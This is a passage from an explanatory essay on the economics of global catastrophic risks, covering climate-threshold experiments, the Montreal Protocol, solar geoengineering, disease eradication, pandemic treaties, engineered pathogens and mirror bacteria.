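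Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blames the ban on talking and argues that a treaty would have solved the problem. Suppose the six players sign a treaty that asks each for €20, and one drops out. The remaining five know that the leaver will make up any shortfall of up to €36, because paying €36 leaves a certain €4, the same as the average result of paying nothing. They therefore give only €84 between them, or €16.80 each, and each keeps €23.20. The leaver has to pay the missing €36 and ends up with €4 instead of €20. Nobody gains by leaving, so the treaty needs no penalties because, in Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

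This depends on the leaver believing that the five will stop at €84. If the leaver refuses to pay, the five each face a 90 per cent chance of losing their remaining €23.20. They could avoid that by raising their contributions to €24 each, which would leave them €16 each. A leaver who expects them to do so will contribute nothing and keep all €40. Barrett assumes that the members can commit themselves first because treaties bind those who sign them, but real governments might back down and contribute more.

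Later experiments also suggest that talking helps groups cooperate. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of the game by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, with a 50 per cent risk of loss, in which some groups could announce non-binding pledges. Pledges raised the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent in groups of equally rich players, and from 20 to 60 per cent in unequal groups, because the rich could signal early that they would pay more.

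In another experiment in that review, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues gave some players four times as much money as others and varied who was at greater risk. When everybody had the same money and the same risk, 88 per cent of groups reached the target, compared with 75 per cent when the rich players faced the greater risk and only 13 per cent when the poor players did. The last case most resembles the real climate, since poor countries generally face the worst of climate change and rich ones emit far more per person.

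### When nobody knows where the edge is

Nobody knows how much warming would push an ice sheet past its tipping point. Barrett worked out that uncertainty about such a threshold matters far more for collective action than uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this idea on 500 students in groups of ten.

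Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each, which stood for ordinary emissions cuts, and up to ten at €1 each, which stood for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip a player gave to the group paid each member €0.05. If the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was exactly 150 chips in some sessions, while in others a computer picked it at random from a range centred on 150 after the players had chosen.

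An expensive chip costs its giver €1 and pays back €0.05, so withholding one saves €0.95. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have given just enough, withholding one chip causes the disaster and costs €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 145 to 155 and the group is aiming for 155, withholding one chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is €1.50, so giving the chip is still better. If the range is 140 to 160, the chance rises by only 5 points and the expected loss is €0.75, so withholding is better. Withholding becomes better once the range is wider than about 16 chips (15 ÷ 0.95).

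| Threshold (chips) | Loss a player risks by withholding one chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, even though the group as a whole still had a great deal to gain. When the threshold could fall anywhere from 140 to 160, an expensive chip was worth €8 to the ten players together but only €0.80 to the player who paid for it. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, covered in Hurlstone and colleagues' review, the threshold was certain but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided the disaster.

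Better science might therefore help by narrowing the range, but it would have to narrow it far more than climate scientists now can. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of six began with a threshold that could lie anywhere from $0 to $240, and some learned halfway through that the range was narrower. A warning that placed the threshold between $84 and $156 made no difference. One that placed it between $108 and $132 raised contributions and more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster, though many groups could still fail.

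The effect of uncertainty may also be less general than the chip experiment implies. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by the same three researchers (Hurlstone, White and Newell), reports a larger game with 750 people. Groups who knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens gave about as much as groups who knew it was 100. Uncertainty lowered contributions only when the average threshold was 150, which required players to give up three-quarters of their money. Climate change looks more like this demanding case because it requires deep emissions cuts.

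Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the Paris Agreement's method by letting players grade one another's pledges and contributions. Grading led players to pledge more but hardly changed their contributions. Barrett told Dreifus (2015), in *The Next Move for Planet Earth*, that the players missed their collective goal every time.

Experiments in which students play for a few euros in an afternoon are weak evidence about governments that negotiate for decades, and not everyone thinks free riding is the main problem. In Inside Climate News' 2021 article *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the political scientist Jessica Green said the main problem was the influence of fossil fuel companies over national politics. Nathaniel Keohane, who heads a climate think tank, said in the same article that the agreement was beginning to work as intended. The targets submitted since then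 are more consistent with the laboratory results than with his assessment.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Protecting the ozone layer is a summation good too, so each country was tempted to free ride. Article 4 discouraged this by banning members from trading in these chemicals with non-members. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, describe how this left non-members selling to a shrinking part of the world economy.

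Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 4, and its trade in goods that depend on them is worth 10. It benefits from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it joins the Montreal Protocol, which bans members from trading these goods with non-members. If members make up 20 per cent of its market, staying out costs it 2 in lost trade, so it stays out. If they make up 60 per cent, staying out costs 6, so it joins, which increases the members' share and the pressure on the next country. The country breaks even at 40 per cent. The protocol was to take effect only once states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the ban covered most of the market from the beginning. The ban also stopped production from shifting to non-members, because a factory that moved there could not sell back to its old customers.

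Poorer countries got help as well as threats. More than 140 of them got ten extra years to begin their cuts, and a fund financed by rich members has supported over 8,600 projects. India, which had planned to expand its CFC industry, joined in 1992, when its export market was shrinking and funding was available. Outside the polar regions, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

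Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the response in 2015, when India planned to double its coal mining and other governments hardly reacted. Under a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, they would have offered to pay the extra cost of cleaner power and threatened to restrict trade with India if it refused.

Barrett admits that the comparison has limits. CFCs went into a narrow range of products, whereas fossil fuels are used throughout the economy, and DuPont, the leading American maker of CFCs, had substitutes it hoped to sell. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on the protocol for the US government, recalls that the industry opposed it up to the signing and found substitutes remarkably quickly afterwards, so the protocol created some of the support that people now credit for its success.

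The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club, whose members would cut emissions and put tariffs on everyone outside. Barrett fears that the outsiders would retaliate. A small club imposing tariffs on most of the world would also be below the tipping point in the example, so staying out would be cheaper than joining. Barrett prefers separate agreements for particular gases and industries, modeled on the Kigali Amendment of 2016. That amendment uses the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, and could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

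### Reflecting sunlight

Like Tambora, the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines formed sulphur droplets, which cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Aircraft could do this deliberately by releasing sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where winds would spread it round the world. Blocking about 1 per cent of sunlight would offset a degree or more of warming. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue for as long as anyone wanted the cooling.

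Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C, so avoiding half a degree of warming through emissions cuts means emitting about 1.1 trillion tonnes less. China emits about 12 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels. If it stopped completely tomorrow, it would take about ninety years to avoid half a degree, and any other country would take much longer. A single state with enough aircraft could cool the planet by half a degree within a few years of reaching full scale.

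A large state could also afford to cool the planet alone. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that developing the aircraft and starting a programme would cost about $3.5 billion, and that running it would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year over the first 15 years. Smith later estimated that a larger programme would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. At that rate, half a degree would cost $9 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of national output for any of the twenty or so countries with economies above a trillion dollars.

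No existing aircraft can carry heavy loads to 20 kilometres, so a state would have to develop one, which would give other states several years' notice of a programme. But in 2025 Alistair Duffey and colleagues found that a modified Boeing 777 could instead release sulphur at 13 kilometres over high latitudes, where the stratosphere begins lower down. This method needs about three times as much sulphur for the same cooling, and most of the cooling happens near the poles.

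Reflecting sunlight would cool the planet but leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would go on becoming more acidic. Rainfall would also change unevenly. Models by Jim Haywood and colleagues suggest that spraying reflective particles only in the northern hemisphere would bring drought to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, while spraying only in the southern hemisphere would make it wetter. A northern state that sprayed only its own hemisphere could therefore cause a famine in Africa.

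### The free driver

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, called this the "free driver" problem in a 2015 article on governing it. The world gets too little of an expensive protection because each state waits for others to pay, but cooling is so cheap that the state that wants the most can supply it, and everyone else has to live with the result. Cooling is a best-shot good, but more of it isn't always better.

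Suppose five countries of equal weight want different amounts of cooling. A wants none, B wants 0.2°C, C wants 0.5°C, D wants 0.8°C and E wants 1.5°C. If each may act alone, E sprays enough for 1.5°C and the others have no reason to spray. Weitzman proposed voting on the amount, with the required majority depending on how harmful too much cooling is compared with too little. If a degree too much does as much harm as a degree too little, a simple majority is right, and cooling stops at 0.5°C because only D and E want more. If a degree too much does three times the harm, each increase should need three-quarters of the votes. Cooling then stops at 0.2°C, because four of the five countries support that much but only three support more.

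The vote works only if E and every other state able to run a programme accept it. Protection against unwanted cooling therefore depends on mutual restraint among perhaps twenty states, and one defector is enough to break it. In practice, probably fewer states could sustain a programme than the costs suggest. A fleet flying every day for decades would be easy to see and shoot down, and other governments could impose sanctions or release a warming gas to cancel the effect. A small country facing deadly heat could hardly continue if the United States or China objected. Either of those two could probably continue despite objections, as could a coalition backed by one of them.

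### If the spraying stopped

If a programme that had been offsetting 1°C of warming ended suddenly, the droplets would be gone within a couple of years and much of that warming would return in about a decade. The world now warms by about a quarter of a degree per decade. Farmers and wild species would have far less time to adjust than if the warming had come gradually.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that the danger of rapid warming if the cooling stopped is easy to exaggerate. The droplets stay in the air long enough to give other states months to take over, and any state able to do so would have a strong reason to. Because only one state needs to supply the cooling, it is well protected against the loss of a single supplier, but not against a disaster that disables all the possible suppliers, such as a large nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob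 Haqq-Misra called this a "double catastrophe" in 2013, because the survivors of the first disaster would then face rapid warming too. After a nuclear war that filled the sky with soot, the warming would arrive as the soot cleared.

A programme can also end gradually, with less spraying each year, but only if carbon dioxide in the air has fallen in the meantime. One state can therefore start cooling the planet, but stopping safely depends on emissions cuts by nearly every state.

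### Who is preparing to do it

Research has moved from models towards equipment. In May 2025 Britain's research agency ARIA announced £57 million for work on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. In October 2025 Stardust, a company founded by former Israeli government scientists, raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particle and the means to spray it, which it hopes to sell to governments. But in June 2025 Florida made it a crime to release substances to change the weather or sunlight, and Mexico said in 2023 that it would ban such experiments after an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur there without permission.

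In October 2026, UNEP found that the world will pass 1.5°C and should keep the overshoot small and short, which is likely to strengthen the case for temporary cooling. Countries that face the worst heat have the most to gain from cooling but, apart from India, mostly lack the money or the air power to do it themselves. Some can afford sea walls and cooler housing, but low-lying island states such as the Marshall Islands have little high ground to retreat to.

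International rules on deliberate cooling are weak. In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention asked one another to avoid large-scale geoengineering, but the request isn't binding and the United States doesn't belong to the convention. In early 2024 governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up a panel of experts. If a state began spraying next year and the monsoon failed the year after, its neighbours would probably blame the spraying, and scientists might need many years of data to tell whether it was the cause.

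## Natural pandemics

A pandemic can begin in almost any country, whereas only a rich state could cool the planet deliberately. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 per cent of the world's population. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021, the first two years of Covid-19, than would have died at normal death rates.

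Governments have wiped out only one human disease, smallpox, and they cannot count on doing the same to a new virus. The virus that causes Covid-19, for example, also infects animals, and people's immunity to it fades.

### Why every country had to stop smallpox

When nobody is immune, each person with an infectious disease passes it to an average of R₀ others. If a fraction p of the population is immune, the average falls to (1 − p) × R₀. The disease dies out once this average is below one, so more than 1 − 1/R₀ of the population must be immune. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, puts R₀ at about 6 for polio, so about 83 per cent of people must be immune. For measles, R₀ can be more than 12, which requires about 92 per cent or more.

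A country above that level eliminates the disease at home. The world eradicates it only when the country with the lowest immunity also passes that level, however high the average is. Botswana eliminated smallpox, but the disease returned from South Africa. Countries free of smallpox therefore had to keep vaccinating, and in 1968 the United States was spending $140 million a year to keep it out.

Barrett's 2016 paper models disease eradication as a simple game, which is described in Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021). A country that only controls the disease gets a payoff of β. If it eliminates the disease at home while another country still has it, it gets α, which is less than β because vaccinating the last few people is expensive and it must keep vaccinating afterwards. If every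 country eliminates the disease, each also gets a dividend D from never having to vaccinate again, and α + D is more than β. The slides' table uses β = 6, α = 4 and D = 5.

| What the country does | Some other country keeps the disease | All the others eliminate it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the disease | 6 | 6 |
| Eliminates the disease | 4 | 9 |

In the Great Lakes example, each country gained by polluting, whatever the other did. Here a country that holds out when all the others have eliminated the disease cuts its own payoff from 9 to 6, so it has no reason to free ride. But it has no reason to go first unless it expects the others to follow. With these payoffs, elimination is worth trying if the chance that all the others will finish is above 40 per cent. About 30 countries still had smallpox in 1967. If their chances of finishing were independent and equal, each would need a chance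 of about 97 per cent to meet that threshold.

Coordination is not always enough, as Barrett showed in the earlier paper. The last country to eliminate a disease rids the whole world of it, but counts only its own gain, which shrinks as fewer infections arrive from its neighbours. Suppose the dividend for the last country is only 1, because it never spent much on vaccination. Elimination is then worth 5 to it and control is worth 6, so it prefers control. If there are four other countries, that choice costs them 3 each, or 12 in all. They could pay the last country 2 to finish and still be 10 better off. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a review of such studies, judges two cases the most likely, one in which countries need assurance about the others and one in which the last country needs an inducement.

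Free riding returns if eradication is not the goal. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models 15 identical countries that vaccinate indefinitely against a disease that travellers carry between them. Each country benefits from its neighbours' vaccination and so vaccinates less itself. Without a penalty for staying out, only three would stick to a joint programme.

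### How the campaign reached the last countries

Governments doubted that other countries would finish eradicating smallpox, and some didn't much care. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a 1960 WHO conference urged all affected countries to vaccinate at the same time, but Brazil and many African states declined. In 1966 the campaign's budget passed by two votes in the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members meet. The WHO's director-general was so sure the campaign would fail that he wanted an American in charge to take the blame, and the job went to the epidemiologist Donald Henderson.

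From 1967 the WHO had money of its own to offer countries that joined the smallpox eradication programme, and Cohen considers this critical even though the sums were small. Ethiopia had "absolutely no interest" in joining, partly because it was busy with malaria. In much of Africa the common strain of smallpox was also little worse than chickenpox, so countries there had less to gain from eliminating it. Ethiopia agreed only after an Austrian doctor who knew the emperor well intervened.

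In its smallpox campaign, the WHO first asked countries to vaccinate 80 per cent of their people, then everyone, but the disease survived in pockets that vaccinators had missed. Field workers then began to look for cases and concentrate vaccination around them. This worked because smallpox spreads fairly slowly and causes an unmistakable rash. It made the job easier for weak governments too, because they no longer had to vaccinate nearly the whole population. A freeze-dried vaccine that survived the heat also helped, as did a forked needle that needed only a quarter of the usual dose.

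By 1973 only five countries still had smallpox. In India the campaign paid 100 rupees for news of an unknown outbreak, and the Tata company helped vaccinate people in the state of Bihar. In Bangladesh some vaccinators broke down doors and chased people who ran away. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

### Who paid, and what they saved

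The smallpox eradication campaign of 1967 to 1979 cost about $298 million, of which countries that had smallpox paid $200 million and foreign donors paid $98 million. Henderson said the affected countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication in 1958, and the United States donated most of the vaccine. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* explains that both superpowers wanted to stop importing cases and to show what they could do for poor countries.

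Ending its own precautions saved the United States $140 million a year, enough to have repaid the whole foreign contribution in about eight months and the cost of the entire campaign in just over two years, ignoring inflation. In Barrett's earlier ranking of countries by benefit, B₁ (the benefit to the top-ranked country) was greater than C (the campaign's total cost), so the United States had reason to pay for everything. Jones & Bartlett Learning, which published a textbook case on the campaign, calculates that the United States saves the equivalent of all its contributions every 26 days.

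Yet the campaign was always short of money. During its first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, finds this puzzling, since the global benefits were over 400 times the costs and theory predicts no free riding over either elimination or aid. Part of the explanation may be that the WHO's malaria campaign had just failed, so donors expected to lose their money. But the shortage continued after the smallpox campaign had shown that it could work, which suggests that governments also relied on one another to pay.

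### Why polio has proved harder

Governments set out in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. They are now 26 years past that deadline, and the overruns have discouraged donors from backing a similar campaign against measles, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*.

Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so by the time doctors see a case, the virus may have infected hundreds of people. Vaccinating only the people around each known case therefore fails, and health workers have to test sewage for the virus and vaccinate nearly every child several times.

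The cheap oral polio vaccine is also a problem because it contains a weakened live virus, which can spread where few children are immune and regain the ability to paralyse. In April 2016 about 155 countries removed one of the three strains, type 2, from their oral vaccine within two weeks. But vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating, and it has since paralysed more than 3,000 children.

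In the model, α is lower for polio than for smallpox because elimination costs more, and D is smaller because cautious governments would probably keep vaccinating for years after the last case. Countries would also have to coordinate again when they stopped vaccinating, since any country still using the live vaccine could reinfect those that had stopped.

War and mistrust also make eradication harder. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination after rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread from Nigeria to about twenty countries that had been free of it. Wild polio has lasted longest in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where the Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination and gunmen have killed vaccinators. In the first five years of the polio campaign in the Americas, governments paid $74 million and donors $46 million, according to Ohiri,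 Aniebo and Akinlade (2022), in *Rethinking malaria*. The region eliminated wild polio in the early 1990s but still vaccinates because other countries have not eliminated it.

### The first weeks of a new virus

The country where a new outbreak begins has a chance to stop it that no other country has. If cases double every three days, a three-week delay turns 10 cases into 1,280. If each patient has had 20 close contacts, health workers must trace about 25,600 people instead of 200. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in 2020 that if China had imposed its restrictions three weeks earlier, it would have had 95 per cent fewer cases by the end of February.

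Other countries can still stop an outbreak that the first country fails to contain. In 2003, SARS reached about 29 countries and infected some 8,000 people, but every place it reached stopped it. This was possible largely because people with SARS infected others mainly when they were visibly ill, whereas people with Covid-19 often did so before they had symptoms. Even SARS had to be contained everywhere it had arrived, though not in every country.

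Reporting an outbreak can be expensive. In November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe. Suppose a country expects to lose $5 billion in trade and tourism if it reports an outbreak, and to gain $3 billion from containing it early. Its government will be tempted to keep quiet, even if other countries would gain $300 billion from a prompt report. Those countries could easily cover the $2 billion difference, but the government would have to believe their promise before the outbreak began. A World Bank fund created after the West African Ebola epidemic paid out $196 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, when the virus had already spread almost everywhere.

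The decision to conceal an outbreak is sometimes local. In the first days of January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about the new illness. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and the government confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people.

### Inventing a vaccine and sharing it

Once the genome was public, a few firms could work on a vaccine for everybody. Less than eleven months after the genome's release, on 2 December 2020, Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials, made by Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. The United States alone spent roughly $18 billion developing and buying vaccines in its emergency programme. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths worldwide in their first year.

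The knowledge of how to make COVID-19 vaccines was a best-shot good, but each dose protected mainly the person who received it. Rich countries had ordered most of the early supply in advance. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to supply 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. It had relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India stopped most vaccine exports that spring when its own epidemic surged, much as it had stopped rice exports in 2007. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

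Leaving invention to a few states also exposes everyone else to their politics. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and BioNTech had made so quickly.

### Closing the border

A government can also try to keep the virus out. In 1918 American Samoa turned ships away and had no deaths from influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, New Zealand's administrators let an infected ship dock, and more than a fifth of the people died.

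Partially closing a border only delays a virus's arrival. If cases abroad double every three days, keeping out 99 per cent of infected travellers delays the arrival of any given number of them by about 20 days. To keep a virus out for longer, a country has to quarantine nearly everyone who enters and stamp out the few outbreaks that still occur.

New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners on 19 March 2020 and had eliminated COVID-19 by June. It reopened in stages in 2022, after about 90 per cent of people over 12 had received two doses of vaccine. Michael Plank and colleagues estimate that New Zealand's deaths from 2020 to 2023 were less than 1 per cent above the expected number. In 2020 and 2021, New Zealand and Australia had fewer deaths than expected, while the United States had about 930,000 more. At the American rate, New Zealand would have had about 14,000 more deaths than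 expected in those two years.

New Zealand's economy shrank by about a tenth in the second quarter of 2020 and recovered in the third. The loss of foreign tourism, which had brought in about a fifth of export earnings, lasted longer. Thousands of citizens abroad had to enter a lottery for quarantine rooms, and in 2022 a court ruled that the system had unjustifiably limited their right to come home. Fiji's economy, which depends far more on tourists, shrank by about 17 per cent in 2020.

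Most countries could not have copied New Zealand. Many already had undetected outbreaks by February 2020. Well over a million Europeans commute across a national border, and lorries carry much of Europe's food between countries. Poor countries mostly lacked the hotels, tests and staff for mass quarantine. Closure was still possible for some countries with land borders. Vietnam, which borders China, Laos and Cambodia, had only 35 Covid-19 deaths up to April 2021. But it had vaccinated few people when the more infectious Delta variant broke through, and over 30,000 had died by the end of the year. Hong Kong had plenty of vaccine but failed to persuade most of its oldest residents to take it, and more than 9,000 people died there in early 2022.

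Border closure, the best-known national hedge against a pandemic, is a temporary measure until a vaccine arrives, and the vaccines New Zealand used were all developed abroad. Closing borders to a country that has just reported an outbreak also gives the next country with an outbreak a reason not to report it.

### The Pandemic Agreement and the WHO

A new global treaty, the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025), is meant to give countries a reason to quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, they would receive some of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies developed from them. Participating manufacturers would aim to provide the WHO with 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic. According to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, at least half of that would be free and the rest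 affordably priced.

Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. A 20 per cent share would have been 2.2 billion, more than enough to give two doses to each of the roughly 700 million people in the poorest countries.

In May 2025, 124 countries voted for the agreement in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained (Greenup and Morich, *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted*, 2025). But no country can sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on how the sharing will work. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and now have until May 2027. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

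The dispute over sharing pathogen samples goes back to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. A 2011 WHO scheme settled the dispute for influenza only. African countries now want pathogen samples and data to stay under national or regional control, and want companies to sign a benefit-sharing contract before they get access (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

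*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that this gives poor countries little leverage, because companies can get a pathogen elsewhere. Within weeks of a pandemic's start, dozens of countries have the virus and its genome is online. Love would impose the obligation when a government authorises or buys a company's product. But poor countries buy little, so the plan would depend on the United States, the European Union and a few other large markets imposing the obligation on their own manufacturers. Pakistan responds to this kind of objection that countries will share samples quickly only if they can trace what happens to them and see what they get in return.

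The WHO Pandemic Agreement will take effect after 60 ratifications, but those 60 countries might include neither the one where the next outbreak starts nor those with the vaccine factories. The promise of vaccines would also not compensate a country for the trade and tourism it loses by reporting an outbreak.

The International Health Regulations already required governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for surveillance, but no penalties. The amendments will improve surveillance in the weakest countries if donors pay, but will do little about a government that would rather hide an outbreak.

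The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the WHO on 22 January 2026. It can still detect outbreaks on its own soil, so the larger effect of its departure is the loss of money that helped other countries detect theirs. It had been the WHO's largest funder, and the remaining members have cut the organisation's budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. It has also been negotiating its own health agreements with African governments, asking for outbreak samples in return for aid. If it gets them, the treaty's bargain weakens, because American companies would have the pathogens without having to share the vaccines.

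### What a few states could pay for

In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. Marco Marani and colleagues had put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at about 2 per cent a year. If such a pandemic cost the United States a tenth of one year's output, about $3 trillion, its expected loss would be $60 billion a year. The United States would then benefit from paying the full $10.5 billion by itself if doing so reduced the risk by a little over a sixth. If the European Union and China faced similar losses and the three split the bill equally, a reduction of about 6 per cent would be enough for each.

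Nobody knows whether better surveillance would reduce the risk by that much. Each of the three would also prefer that the others pay, an objection Anomaly raised to Barrett's argument for aid.

Such money could pay for laboratories in countries that have few, compensation for countries that report outbreaks early, and vaccine factories outside the usual exporting countries. These would replace much of what a universal effort is meant to supply, and the laboratories would also help to detect an engineered pathogen. Outsiders have made up for weak health systems before, in the smallpox campaign, which had staff from 73 countries and got much of its vaccine from two.

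Money is less useful when a government refuses to cooperate. Ethiopia's emperor was open to persuasion, but China did not admit a full WHO-led team to study the origins of Covid-19 until January 2021, and then withheld some of the raw data on early cases. Other countries can partly get round a refusal by testing arriving travellers and the sewage from their aircraft, as the United States began to do during Covid-19. But these tests find a virus only after it has left its country of origin, and if cases double every three days, they increase fivefold with each week of delay.

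## Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

An engineered pathogen could start a pandemic just as a natural one does, but someone has to make it first. Prevention depends on how many people can make one and whether all of them refrain or at least keep it contained.

In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh says that a laboratory could let a dangerous pathogen escape, a state could build one as a weapon, or terrorists could release one. A natural pathogen that kills its victims quickly has less time to spread, but a designer might combine traits that rarely occur together in nature.

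Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. A religious sect in Oregon caused 751 of the injuries in 1984 by contaminating salad bars, and the anthrax letters of 2001 caused five of the deaths. Leigh thinks terrorists kept trying but lacked the ability to do more harm, and that cheaper biotechnology and AI models may now be giving them that ability.

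### How small risks add up

Suppose that n states are able to make a pathogen that could cause a global catastrophe, and that each has a chance p of a disastrous lapse in any year. If the lapses are independent, the chance that every state avoids one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses invented values of n and p.

| Capable states | Yearly chance of a lapse in each | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
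|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 45% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 40 | 1% | 33% | over 99% |
| 190 | 0.1% | 17% | 98% |

A lapse is more likely among 190 states than among ten, even if each of the 190 is ten times as careful. If the number of states able to make these organisms grows from 10 to 40, each must cut its risk to about a quarter of what it was to keep the total risk the same.

Some states are also less careful than others. If nine have a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent each and a tenth has a risk of 5 per cent, the combined risk is 5.9 per cent. Halving the risk in all nine lowers the total only to 5.4 per cent, while halving it in the tenth lowers the total to 3.4 per cent. The nine would do better to pay for safer laboratories in the tenth country than to improve their own.

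Most past lapses have not ended in catastrophe. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, cite a count of roughly 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people to high-risk pathogens. Most were accidents, and few went beyond a handful of people. One probable exception is the influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977, which was so similar to a strain from about 1950 that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

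### Bacteria built the other way round

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed molecules and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to flip at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

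In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024), 38 scientists from nine countries warned against building mirror bacteria. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of them had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

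The immune system recognises bacteria largely through proteins that bind to molecules on bacterial surfaces, and these proteins usually don't bind to the mirror images of those molecules. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which prompts other cells to respond. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut up and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria could enter the same way but might keep multiplying. Cooper and Sweere compare this with two inherited disorders that each disable one part of the immune system. At least 40 per cent of patients with these disorders die despite intensive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables.

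Natural predators probably would not control mirror bacteria either. Viruses, which kill more bacteria than anything else does, could not reproduce inside a mirror cell, and the single-celled animals that eat bacteria could hardly digest one. Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few predators.

### The critics' doubts

Mirror bacteria could not use much of the world's food, because most sugars and amino acids have the wrong handedness for them. Cooper and Sweere expect them to grow more slowly but not starve, since some nutrients have no handedness. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) models their competition with natural organisms and concludes that it would strongly limit their spread. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* presents the modelling as an argument that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the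 wild.

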